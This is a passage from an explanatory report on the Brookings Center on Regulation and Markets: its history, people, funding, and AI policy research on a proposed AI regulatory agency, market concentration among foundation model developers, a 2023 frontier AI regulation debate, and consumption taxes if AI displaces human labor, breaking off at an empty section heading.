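# The Brookings Center on Regulation and Markets and its research on AI policy

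## What the center is, how it works and who funds Brookings

The Center on Regulation and Markets is part of the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit think tank in Washington, DC, founded in 1916. It belongs to Economic Studies, the Brookings research program with the largest budget. The center's authors, most of them economists, study how government rules affect firms, workers and consumers. Brookings' *About the Center* lists five areas of work: AI and emerging technologies, climate change and carbon pricing, the future of work, financial markets and fintech (new technology in finance), and consumer protection.

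AI is one of several subjects the center studies. Sanjay Patnaik directs the center, and his curriculum vitae, *Sanjay Patnaik* (2026), lists forty Brookings events he took part in between February 2021 and December 2025. Judging by their titles, ten of them were about AI.

Economists usually begin an argument about regulation with market failure, a situation in which buyers and sellers acting freely leave society worse off than it could be. A textbook example is a factory that doesn't pay for the damage its smoke causes. A rule can correct the failure, but it also has costs, so the center's researchers ask whether the benefits outweigh them. Their work on AI therefore focuses more on monopoly, job loss, taxation and credit than on how the models work.

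### Origins

Ted Gayer, an economist who then ran Economic Studies, founded the center in late 2016. He said "we just launched it a couple months ago" in a Brookings podcast episode on January 27, 2017, *The top economic issues in 2017* (2017), and said much the same when he opened a panel on February 16, *Pursuing Regulatory Excellence* (2017). Aaron Klein, an economist who had worked on financial regulation at the Treasury, became the center's policy director in 2016, according to his curriculum vitae, *Aaron D. Klein* (2016).

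In the 1990s Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank further to the right, ran a similar center, the Joint Center on Regulatory Studies. Gayer belonged to it on the AEI side, but it no longer existed when he came to Brookings in 2009. "I wanted to start something up again," he said in October 2017 at a center event, Brookings' *Can Trump's Ambitious Deregulatory Agenda Succeed?* Brookings started the new center alone. Gayer said its goal was to improve regulatory policy through independent research on how regulation performs and how agencies make it.

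Gayer presented a paper that day with Philip Wallach of Brookings and Robert Litan, then at the Council on Foreign Relations. It is a good guide to how the center reasons. President Trump had ordered agencies to remove two regulations for every new one and had capped the regulatory costs each agency could add per year. Gayer objected that a cap on costs ignores benefits. Suppose one rule has high costs and much higher benefits, while another has low costs and slightly higher benefits. An agency under a cap may have to choose the second rule even though an economist would prefer the first. He acknowledged that the cap had a political logic, since agencies may regulate too much and are slow to drop old rules that do little good. On the same day, the center put a tracker of the administration's deregulation online. The tracker's successor, the Reg Tracker, now follows selected important federal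 rules through the rulemaking process.

AI had little place in these plans. Gayer mentioned it on the podcast as a possible source of job losses, comparable to the factory closures that followed the opening of trade with China. He argued that government could not do much to stop such changes and should not try, but could make the economy better able to absorb them.

### The people who work on AI

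Patnaik took over as director in 2020. He trained as an applied economist at Harvard, after degrees in Vienna that combined economics and business engineering with computer science, and became known for studying the European Union's carbon permit market. His role in the center's AI work has mainly been as an organizer. He announced its series on the subject in October 2021, set up its private forum for companies and officials in 2023, and has introduced or moderated most of its AI events. His own writing on AI includes a 2025 report, written with Malihe Alikhani and Ben Harris, on a national survey of how Americans use it.

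Klein is now a senior fellow at the center. According to Brookings' *Aaron Klein*, he was a deputy assistant secretary at the Treasury from 2009 to 2012 and helped write and pass the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis. His AI work reflects that background, as it deals with lending and the laws against lending discrimination.

The center's best-known writer on advanced AI, Anton Korinek, is an economics professor at the University of Virginia and has a looser tie to Brookings. His curriculum vitae, *Anton Korinek* (2025), lists him as a Rubenstein Fellow at Brookings from 2021 to 2023, a nonresident fellow in 2023–24 and a visiting fellow in 2024–25. A later biography, Brookings' *Anton Korinek*, lists no current Brookings post. From 2021 to 2024 he also led research on the economics of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization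 that began in Oxford. His Brookings reports from those years include a 2021 case for a new federal AI agency and a 2023 conversation on automation with the labor economist David Autor and two chatbots. He and Jai Vipra wrote *Concentrating Intelligence*, on the market structure of AI, which a journal published in January 2025.

Litan is an economist and a lawyer. Early in his career he worked on the Supreme Court case that requires an administration to have evidence for repealing a rule, as it must for making one. He has written with Patnaik about social media companies, and in October 2026 he published a plan for insuring workers displaced by AI.

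Outside authors write much of the rest. In the fall of 2026 the center published Guy Ben-Ishai and Neil Thompson on workforce policy, then Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard on the early effects of generative AI on jobs. Within a year, the center can publish both an author who expects AI to replace most human labor and one who finds small effects so far in the same series. Brookings' *Introduction to the Series on Regulatory Process and Perspective*, from the center's first months, carries the standard notice that each publication "represents the sole views of its author(s)".

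### From an idea to a publication

The center's research reaches the public through three main channels. The most academic is a set of numbered working papers, in which staff and outside contributors present new evidence or theory. These papers are not limited to AI. Numbers 6 to 8, all from 2023 and written by Patnaik alone or with a co-author, dealt with carbon permits, climate risk and the political strategies of firms. Shorter reports and commentaries on AI appear in the Brookings series *The Economics and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, which also lists related events. Two sister series cover modern markets and finance.

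The center also holds public events. In 2021 Patnaik interviewed John Allen, then president of Brookings, and Darrell West, a Brookings scholar of technology policy, about policymaking and AI. Later events covered ChatGPT and the future of work (March 2023), the Hollywood actors' strike as a preview of conflicts over AI (November 2023), and economic mobility (June 2026).

In 2023 Patnaik also started the AI Policy Idea Incubator, an invitation-only forum, because, in his view, the companies that build AI know far more about it than the officials who must regulate it. The forum brings companies and officials together with academics and think-tank researchers. Brookings lists its initial subjects as productivity, competition, and the future and meaning of work.

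The first meeting, a virtual roundtable on June 20, 2023, covered the regulation of frontier AI and how government could build the capacity to regulate, including how to attract and keep skilled staff. The second, on May 9, 2024, covered competition, labor markets, industry trends and policy challenges, US competitiveness, and national security and geopolitics. The third, on April 23, 2025, covered recent advances and the outlook for AI capabilities, federal and state legislation, and the effects of AI on jobs, growth and productivity.

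Some terms from these meetings recur throughout the center's work. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that is trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as technology advances, so a law that refers to frontier AI needs a test for deciding which ones count. The concern at the June 2023 roundtable was foundation models capable enough to endanger public safety. Transformative AI is defined by its economic effect. In the strict sense used in the center's 2026 tax paper, it means AI that can do virtually all economically valuable work. The organizers of the Incubator use the term more loosely, for AI that could greatly change the economy even while people still do much of the work.

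Frontier AI is an example of a subject that moved through these channels. In 2022 Korinek helped organize a Brookings and GovAI conference on governing transformative AI. The Incubator roundtable followed in June 2023. In July GovAI published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by a large group that included Korinek, and in September Patnaik held a public event on the same subject. A larger conference on frontier AI came a year later. People and ideas clearly passed between these projects. It is harder to say how much the roundtable contributed, because the white paper appeared only weeks later and most of it had probably been written before the roundtable met.

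Exchanges like this are useful because officials cannot write sensible rules for systems they do not understand. They also risk what economists call regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen when the agency relies on the industry for information. The Incubator's public page describes the kinds of people who attended and the themes they discussed, but it does not name the participants or record who argued for what, so outsiders can judge the forum only by the published work around it.

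### Other AI work at Brookings

Several groups at Brookings research AI, and readers often see their work under one name. The center is not the main group. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (AIET Initiative) connects researchers across the institution. Its director, Elham Tabassi, came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, where she wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Brookings' *2025 Annual Report* (2025) credits the initiative with a shared vision for AI policy work across the institution.

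The Center for Technology Innovation belongs to a different program, Governance Studies. Nicol Turner Lee has directed it since July 2020. Its scholars write on bias in algorithms, AI in political advertising, and the position of poorer countries in AI governance. They and the economists at the Center on Regulation and Markets can approach the same problem differently. Turner Lee is known for work on detecting and reducing algorithmic bias, while Klein studies unfair lending through the economics of credit and bank regulation.

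The Hamilton Project is closer to the center because both are part of Economic Studies. It publishes policy proposals on growth and economic opportunity, including a 2026 paper on AI that would make workers more valuable instead of replacing them. Patnaik moderated a Hamilton Project event on AI regulation in December 2025. Scholars in another program, Foreign Policy, work on AI competition with China and military uses of AI. Klein is the center's only senior scholar in the annual report's chapter on AI, where he appears as co-organizer of a fintech conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

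### Who pays

Brookings took in $78.2 million in contributions, grants and contracts in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Investments provided another $23 million of its operating revenue. Donors restricted $52.7 million of the contributions, about two thirds. In nonprofit accounting, a restriction ties money to a purpose or a period. It can affect which subjects a scholar has money to study, but it does not give the donor a say in the conclusions. Economic Studies spent $22.5 million, a quarter of all program spending.

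In the annual report Brookings names its donors in bands and not by exact amounts. The printed list includes these technology companies for July 2024 to June 2025:

| Amount | Technology companies |
|---|---|
| $500,000–$999,999 | Amazon |
| $250,000–$499,999 | Meta |
| $100,000–$249,999 | Microsoft, Qualcomm |
| $50,000–$99,999 | Block, DoorDash, HP, Indeed, Netflix, Salesforce, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company |
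| $25,000–$49,999 | Autodesk, Lyft |
| $10,000–$24,999 | Alteryx, Intuit |

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the three listed donors with the largest stake in AI, together gave between $850,000 and about $1.75 million, or roughly one to two percent of the year's contributions, grants and contracts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the printed list, but Brookings offers a fuller version online. Donations from financial companies are also relevant, given Klein's subject. The JPMorgan Chase Foundation gave at least $250,000, and Wells Fargo and the fintech company Chime each gave at least $100,000.

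A small share of Brookings's total funding can still be a large share of one center's budget, and the report breaks spending down only by program. The center lists its own sources of support: the endowed Bernard L. Schwartz chair, which Patnaik holds; the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation; the Alex C. Walker family foundation; Bloomberg Philanthropies; Lyft; and John Mulliken, the founder of a climate project. Lyft is the only technology company among them.

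Brookings does not let companies, corporate foundations or governments give anonymously. Other donors, including individuals, may ask to remain anonymous, and four anonymous donors gave at least $500,000 each in 2024–25.

Apart from gifts to the institution, authors have ties of their own. Korinek joined the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2025, and his Brookings biography mentions this role. Most of his Brookings writing on AI came before the appointment, but his 2026 paper on taxation came after it, and AI companies have a direct interest in tax policy. His research grants came from the Hewlett Foundation and from funders concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, among them Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Just as company money could make research too friendly to the industry, these grants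 could favor authors who expect very powerful AI soon.

Ben-Ishai's current affiliation is less clear. He was head of economic policy research at Google in June 2023, when he appeared on the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Dr. Guy Ben-Ishai on the Economics of AI* (2023). *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, January 2024) argued that AI has economic promise; his co-authors included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and its chief economist, Hal Varian. The center's series page lists his September 2026 paper on workforce policy without an affiliation for either author. Readers should know about his employment at Google, past or present, because the company has an interest in how governments respond to job losses from AI.

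### Disputes over funding

Journalists have challenged Brookings over its donors several times. In September 2014 *The New York Times* reported that foreign governments had given tens of millions of dollars to American think tanks, and that Qatar had agreed to give Brookings $14.8 million over four years. In August 2016 the newspaper described how closely Brookings had worked with Lennar, a homebuilder and corporate donor, on a large development in San Francisco. Brookings leaders answered both reports by denying that donors determine what its scholars conclude.

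A third dispute was closer to technology policy. In December 2018, Isaac Stone Fish wrote in *The Washington Post* about donations from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and about a Brookings paper favorable to the company's surveillance technology for cities. The paper did not come from the Center on Regulation and Markets. The printed donor list for 2024–25 includes neither Huawei nor Qatar, but it does include other governments, such as those of Sweden and Norway.

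The most serious episode came in June 2022, when court filings showed that the FBI was investigating whether Allen, a retired Marine general, had secretly lobbied for Qatar in 2017, before he became president of Brookings. Brookings put him on leave, told staff that the institution was not under investigation, and made Gayer, the center's founder, acting president. Allen denied wrongdoing and resigned within days. In early 2023 his lawyer announced that federal prosecutors had closed the case without charges.

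None of these disputes involved the center's AI research, and there is no public evidence that a donor changed its findings. Some of that research runs against the interests of companies on the donor list, including Meta, which owns Facebook. Korinek drew on the leaked "Facebook Files" when he argued in 2021 for a new agency to regulate advanced AI, and Patnaik and Litan called in 2023 for more regulation of social media companies.

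Donors could influence which questions the center studies or which guests it invites, which would be milder than changing its conclusions. In October 2020, for example, the center held a fireside chat with Loni Mahanta of Lyft, and two months later it published a recorded discussion on the regulation of autonomous vehicles and ridesharing, which is Lyft's business. Because a center that studies those markets has good reason to hear from Lyft whether or not the company donates, such influence is hard to establish from outside.

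## Regulating advanced AI and keeping its market competitive

### The AI Control Council

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, Korinek proposed a federal agency for advanced AI, the AI Control Council, in the Brookings article *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*. His main example was Facebook, so the article is also the center's main argument about how to govern social media platforms.

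Korinek separates the problem of direct control, getting an AI system to do what its operator wants, from that of social control, getting it to act in line with society's aims. Amazon lacked direct control when its résumé-screening software turned out to be biased against women, and so did Microsoft when its chatbot began posting offensive tweets. A company can have full direct control of a system that still harms people, because the harm comes from the company's own goal. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision.

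Facebook fills each user's news feed with the posts its recommendation system predicts that user is most likely to engage with. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published articles based on disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to Haugen, Facebook knew from its own research that Instagram use was associated with serious body-image problems among teenage girls, and did too little about it. A 2018 change intended to encourage "meaningful social interaction" spread outrage instead. Korinek considers most of this a failure of social control, because the system was very good at raising engagement while other things people value suffered. He also sees a failure of direct control, because misinformation spread on the platform even though Mark Zuckerberg set out to promote COVID-19 vaccines in March 2021.

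In Korinek's view, existing regulators leave gaps and mostly act after the damage. The council would fund research on direct control, which companies neglect because much of the benefit goes to others. To improve social control, it would have four powers:

- to monitor AI development and decide which systems fall under its oversight, using criteria such as size, computing power and reach
- to require impact assessments, and to run its own audits and experiments
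- to restrict harmful uses and enforce remedies
- to publish the lessons from the assessments

Existing agencies would still regulate their own fields. If a self-driving car crashed, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would investigate and the council would only advise. The council would take the lead where no agency has authority, as with the effect of social media feeds on mental health. It would share some cases with other agencies. If a social network showed stockbrokers gloomy posts to profit from a falling market, the council would investigate with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

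The plan is clearer about who would act than about what standard they would apply. Americans disagree about what a social network should promote, and an agency that tests a feed against society's aims has to choose among those views. It would also face First Amendment questions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression, but it did not decide whether the same holds for algorithms that respond only to user behavior, which are close to the system Korinek describes.

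### Why AI might become a natural monopoly

Korinek's council dealt with what companies do with powerful AI. Two years later, Vipra and Korinek (2023) examined how many such companies the market would support. Their paper *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, the center's working paper no. 9, argued that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can.

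The argument starts with costs. Training a model is expensive, and the developer pays for it once, however many people use the result. Answering one more query is cheap. If F is the fixed cost of training, q the number of units sold and c the cost of serving one more unit, then:

average cost = F/q + c

In a hypothetical example, if F is $1 billion and c is $1, a firm that sells 100 million units has an average cost of $11, while a firm that sells 1 billion has an average cost of $2. The larger firm can charge $3 and make a profit of $1 billion. At that price the smaller firm loses $800 million, even if its model is just as good.

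Economies of scope add to this advantage. The same model can plan a vacation and check computer code, so its owner can spread the training cost over many industries. Vipra and Korinek write that in the extreme case, developers would be competing for the entire economy.

New firms also need inputs that are hard to get. Large technology companies hold huge private stores of emails, searches and documents that could serve as training data. Computing power is costly and sometimes restricted by contracts. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI, and its investment made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Engineers who can build frontier models take years to train, so a newcomer has to hire them away from leading firms. These barriers are much lower for less capable models. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected a few firms at the frontier and intense competition among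 firms offering less capable models.

In a leaked memo from May 2023, a Google engineer had argued that Google and OpenAI had no lasting advantage, because outsiders could train small open models on the answers of large ones. Vipra and Korinek replied with research showing that such models do well on common questions but lack the range of the models they copy.

Their other worry was vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A developer that also sells office software can favor its own product over a rival's. OpenAI gave selected companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, access to GPT-4 before its release, which gave them a head start on their competitors. Widespread reliance on one model also creates a risk that many users fail together. A hidden bias or a successful attack on the training data could affect every business that builds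 on the model, and the developer could withdraw access from any of them.

### Two remedies that can conflict

Vipra and Korinek recommend two kinds of policy. The first would keep the market contestable, meaning that new firms can enter easily enough to restrain existing ones. Antitrust authorities would review mergers and exclusive cloud deals, collect cost data to detect pricing below cost, and limit contract clauses that stop engineers from changing jobs. Breaking up companies, as the government did with AT&T, would be a last resort.

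The second would treat the leading developers somewhat like electric utilities. Regulators could set standards for safety, privacy and reliability, require equal access for customers, and in some cases cap prices. Vipra and Korinek are cautious about price caps because a regulator may not know a firm's true costs, which change quickly. They also suggest that frontier developers might have to invest in safety research in proportion to the risk, just as large banks must hold capital against losses. AI services would face the same rules as services provided by people, including in lending.

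The two remedies can work against each other, because much of the cost of complying with rules is fixed. In the invented example, a new safety rule that costs every developer $500 million would add 50 cents to the large firm's average cost and $5 to the small firm's. Vipra and Korinek recognize the problem and leave antitrust authorities to compensate for it, but they don't say how much loss of competition a given safety rule would justify.

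They are also undecided on whether market concentration makes AI safer. Competing firms may cut corners on safety as they race each other, and a government can watch a few developers more easily than many. But a firm with monopoly profits can afford to build more powerful models sooner and to spend more on lobbying against the rules. Which effect is larger depends on how the leading firm behaves, so market structure is a poor substitute for safety rules.

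### How the forecast has held up

Korinek and Vipra changed their account as the market changed. They presented a new version in April 2024. The journal *Economic Policy* summarized it in *AI monopolies*, which still warned that the market may become "extremely concentrated." Seven months later, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described fierce competition and treated concentration as a future danger.

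In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outscored the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users judge which of two models gives the better answer. OpenAI's best model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's on a given request. OpenAI had cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months. xAI, Elon Musk's company, reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money could still enter the market.

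A monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut its price too, so a falling price doesn't prove that a market is competitive. Stronger evidence of competition is that, according to many observers, the leading labs were charging barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. In the formula, that is a price close to c, which leaves nothing to pay for F. Firms can't keep prices that low forever. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money until a few survivors took the market, a process they call market tipping.

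Whether AI follows the same path depends on how fast its market grows. Spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. If the fixed cost F triples in the invented example and sales stay at 1 billion units, average cost rises from $2 to $4, and the market has room for fewer firms. If sales triple too, average cost stays at $2. Korinek and Vipra did not know whether fixed costs or sales would grow faster. They also noted that AI has weaker network effects than social media, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins.

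The later paper's remedies are milder. They add shared data, common technical standards that make it easier to switch models, and wider access to research results. They keep little of utility regulation beyond equal access for customers.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the same three developers that Vipra and Korinek named at the frontier in 2023. OpenAI, the early leader, no longer ranks first. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The 2023 paper was right that few firms would lead, but the market has not become a monopoly.

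Growing demand is probably part of the reason. *Concentrating Intelligence* put the whole generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. That is more than thirty times as much, and a cost that tripled every year for three years would grow by about the same factor. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that sales have kept up with training costs well enough to support more than one leader.

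Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also limited the leaders' power. The best-known ones in 2024 came from Meta, but the best now come from Chinese labs and are some months behind the frontier. Part of their progress comes from distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, much as the Google engineer had suggested. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that one US official considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, copying has turned out to be more useful than Vipra and Korinek expected in 2023.

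Their point about computing power has held up better. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported in November 2026 that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

The most serious remaining risk in the later paper is the "intelligence feedback loop," as Korinek and Vipra call it. A lab with better AI can use it to build the next model faster and pull further ahead. In 2024, they cited as evidence that AI produced more than a quarter of Google's new code. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). So far, no lab has used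 this advantage to leave the others behind. But public rankings are an imperfect test of this, because the loop depends on the models that labs use internally, and the leading labs have stronger models than the ones they have released.

### The risk of regulating too early

The center has also published a case for restraint, *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024). The paper starts from a different market failure, which is that firms do too little research even without regulation because they pay for discoveries that others build on for free. Strong rules can make this worse and also discourage firms from trying different approaches.

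The essay by Bryan and Teodoridis responds in part to the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had discussed AI regulation with Korinek at an earlier center event, *The promises and risks of artificial intelligence*. Acemoglu argues that large firms will automate too much and give too little attention to social harm. Bryan and Teodoridis accept that markets can steer technology badly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to steer it well. For example, the European Union's first proposal for an AI Act, in 2021, ran to over 100 pages but did not mention large language models, which became the main concern soon afterward.

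Bryan and Teodoridis use nuclear power as their main historical example. In the 1950s researchers were studying dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts," and safety rules came to favor the same designs. Light water reactors took over the world market, although experts at the time did not consider them the safest or most efficient. Bryan and Teodoridis fear a similar result in AI. A limit on model size, for example, could block research on larger models that might prove easier to understand and control.

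They recommend that governments encourage universities and companies to work together, identify the exact market failure each rule is meant to fix, and keep rules easy to change. They generally prefer liability after harm occurs, and would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. They think even liability can be too strong, because a firm pays for the damage its invention does but doesn't collect all of the benefit.

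Bryan and Teodoridis disagree with Korinek mainly about irreversible mistakes. He argues that a later correction does nothing for people who have already died. Liability also works badly when a harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Bryan and Teodoridis partly allow for this, citing theoretical work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that supports keeping AI out of high-risk sectors until it has proved safe elsewhere, if harms are irreversible and likely to occur together. Their argument is more convincing against broad rules on how to build models than against Korinek's audits, which could give regulators the information they lack.

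### The September 2023 debate

Much the same disagreement had come up a year earlier at the center's public event on frontier AI. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Korinek first interviewed Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science. Lieu had introduced a bipartisan bill in June to create a national commission of experts to advise Congress on which kinds of AI to regulate and how. He wanted the commission to work in public because voters could not know what experts told him in private.

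Lieu preferred regulators to a separate law for each use of AI, partly because his own bill on facial recognition had taken more than two years to write. He also argued that regulators work on a subject every day and can correct their own mistakes, whereas Congress has to pass another law to fix a bad one. He was "agnostic" about Korinek's proposal for a single agency and thought that giving more power to several existing agencies might work as well. He doubted that the government would learn much from a register of advanced models, since so few companies could build them.

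Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist then at the University of Toronto, disagreed with him about the register. Developers would have to disclose their training data, model size, known capabilities and test results, and no one could sell or use an unregistered model. The government could then act quickly by attaching conditions to registration. Hadfield saw this as the start of a new agency, but thought it too early for licenses because nobody yet knew which standards to set. She also mentioned a longer-term idea, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), that governments require companies to buy oversight from private regulators. On that paper, Hadfield listed an affiliation with OpenAI and Jack Clark listed one with Anthropic.

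Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, stressed competition among developers. Each might prefer to move more carefully, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. Shared rules would let them slow down together. Vipra and Korinek had described the same racing problem that month.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the United States already had 434 federal agencies and that many of them were regulating AI in their own fields. He wanted to regulate what AI does rather than how companies build it. He also doubted that controls could work internationally, noting that the United Arab Emirates had just released a powerful open model, that China had 227 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and that countries had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then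 broken it. Hendrycks answered that the supercomputer count mostly measured the wrong kind of chip. He said controls on computing power could work because the United States had considerable influence over the supply of the specialized chips that AI needs.

The speakers were closer on transparency. Thierer accepted some registration and disclosure, with protection for trade secrets, and Hadfield agreed that existing agencies had useful powers. They still disagreed about how much the government could see. Thierer said that no technology had been studied more before its widespread release, while Hadfield pointed out that university researchers could not reproduce or test the largest models on their own. Her point also matters for Thierer's approach, because an agency that regulates only results still has to find out what caused them.

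### Influence on policy

Lieu's commission bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. He later co-chaired a House task force on AI, whose December 2024 report supported leaving regulation to the agencies responsible for each sector. This was one of the two options he had described at Brookings, and Korinek favored the other. The event is evidence of contact between the center and a legislator, but it was not the source of the idea for the commission, because Lieu had introduced his bill three months earlier.

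Antitrust officials came to share many of Vipra and Korinek's concerns, but the timing makes it hard to credit their paper. The Federal Trade Commission had warned about control of data, talent and computing power in generative AI in June 2023, three months before the paper came out. In July 2024 it joined the Justice Department and the British and European competition authorities in a statement on the same concerns.

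In 2023 Vipra and Korinek suggested that competition authorities explain which safety agreements between AI companies they would allow. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued four developers, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (US Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Vipra and Korinek's paper identified the problem early, but this does not show that it shaped the response.

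Testimony by Brookings scholars outside the center can make it look more influential than it is. Nicol Turner Lee addressed a House subcommittee on the future of AI as director of the Center for Technology Innovation (*Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, 2025). In December 2025, she and other Brookings scholars warned about concentrated control of computing power, data and models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Their view supports Vipra and Korinek's, but that is not evidence that the scholars drew on the paper.

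The United States still has no agency like the AI Control Council, though the European Union has come closer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026).

The debate in Washington is now as much about which level of government should regulate AI as about whether to create a new agency. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer asked Congress for a national framework to prevent conflicting state laws. One of his reasons was that AI has strong economies of scale, the same feature that led Vipra and Korinek to recommend closer oversight. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also published by Brookings, Beier and MacCarthy (2026)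 call for a federal law that avoids both pure self-regulation and strict approval before release. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need President Trump's signature.

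## Jobs and taxes if AI replaces human labor

### From today's products to transformative AI

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026), both economists at the University of Virginia, ask how a government could raise money if AI did most of the work. Korinek's main example of harmful AI in 2021 was Facebook's news feed, which billions of people already used, but this paper for the center is about machines that do not exist yet.

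Under the paper's strict definition, transformative AI must be able to do physical work too and be cheap enough to use. AI that replaced every programmer but no plumbers would not qualify.

Korinek's assumption implies that AI will limit wages as well as eliminate many jobs. In earlier waves of automation, people moved into work that machines couldn't do. Transformative AI would leave little such work, and the price of the machine would limit what employers pay people. If a robot can do an hour of cleaning for $3, few people will earn $20 an hour as cleaners.

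The main exception is work that customers want a human to do. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge in a footnote that demand for such work may last, so the loss of jobs is "not a certainty." They study heavy displacement because many experts predict it and because it would require the most change to the tax system. They do not claim that wages must fall in dollars. If output grows enough, workers could earn more than today and still receive a much smaller share of the total.

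### When wages shrink as a share of the economy

The paper divides the transition into two stages. In the first, AI takes over much of the work, but people still own the machines and consume their output. This would hurt US federal revenue, about three quarters of which comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026), a plain-language version of the paper. Payroll taxes bring in 36 percent of the total, and individual income taxes another 49 percent, mostly from wages and retirement income.

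The paper gives a formula for the most that a tax on labor can raise:

maximum labor tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, so 1 − α is the workers' share, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. Suppose ε is 0.5. If capital receives a third of output, roughly its share today, labor taxes can raise at most 50 percent of output. If capital receives 90 percent, the maximum is 9.5 percent, even with a tax rate of 95 percent. American governments now collect about 25 percent of output. With ε at 0.5, labor taxes alone could not raise that much once the workers' share fell below about 29 percent.

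Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption, with a sales tax or the value-added tax (VAT) common in Europe, for example. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys $80 of goods, whether the $100 came from a salary or an inheritance. The tax therefore reaches people who live on capital. If the rate never changes, it also gives people no reason to spend now instead of saving.

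A tax on investment profits discourages saving, but Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between two parts of those profits. The normal return is the minimum an investor needs for an investment to be worthwhile, and taxing it reduces investment. Anything above that is what economists call rent. A government can tax rent heavily without losing the investment, since the investor would have gone ahead for less. Rent can come from land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and monopolies. As labor's share of income falls, finding and taxing rent becomes more worthwhile, though it is hard to tell rent from a reward for taking risks.

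The consumption tax would have to be large. By the paper's rough estimate, a rate of 37.5 percent would replace all current US taxes. In the extreme case with no human labor, the best tax rate in the model has no upper limit, and the government returns the money in equal payments so that everyone consumes the same amount. Real governments would run into evasion long before rates rose that high. People would also do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand because dishwashers had become too expensive. Korinek and Lockwood therefore accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best option, and different rates for different goods, with higher rates where evasion is difficult.

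Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they earn. Equal payments to everyone can more than offset this. Another option is to tax each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with the amount. Neither does much for older people who already paid income tax on the money they saved and would be taxed again when they spent it. The paper acknowledges that an unexpected increase in consumption taxes amounts to a tax on existing wealth, but says little about who would bear it.

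### The harvesting problem

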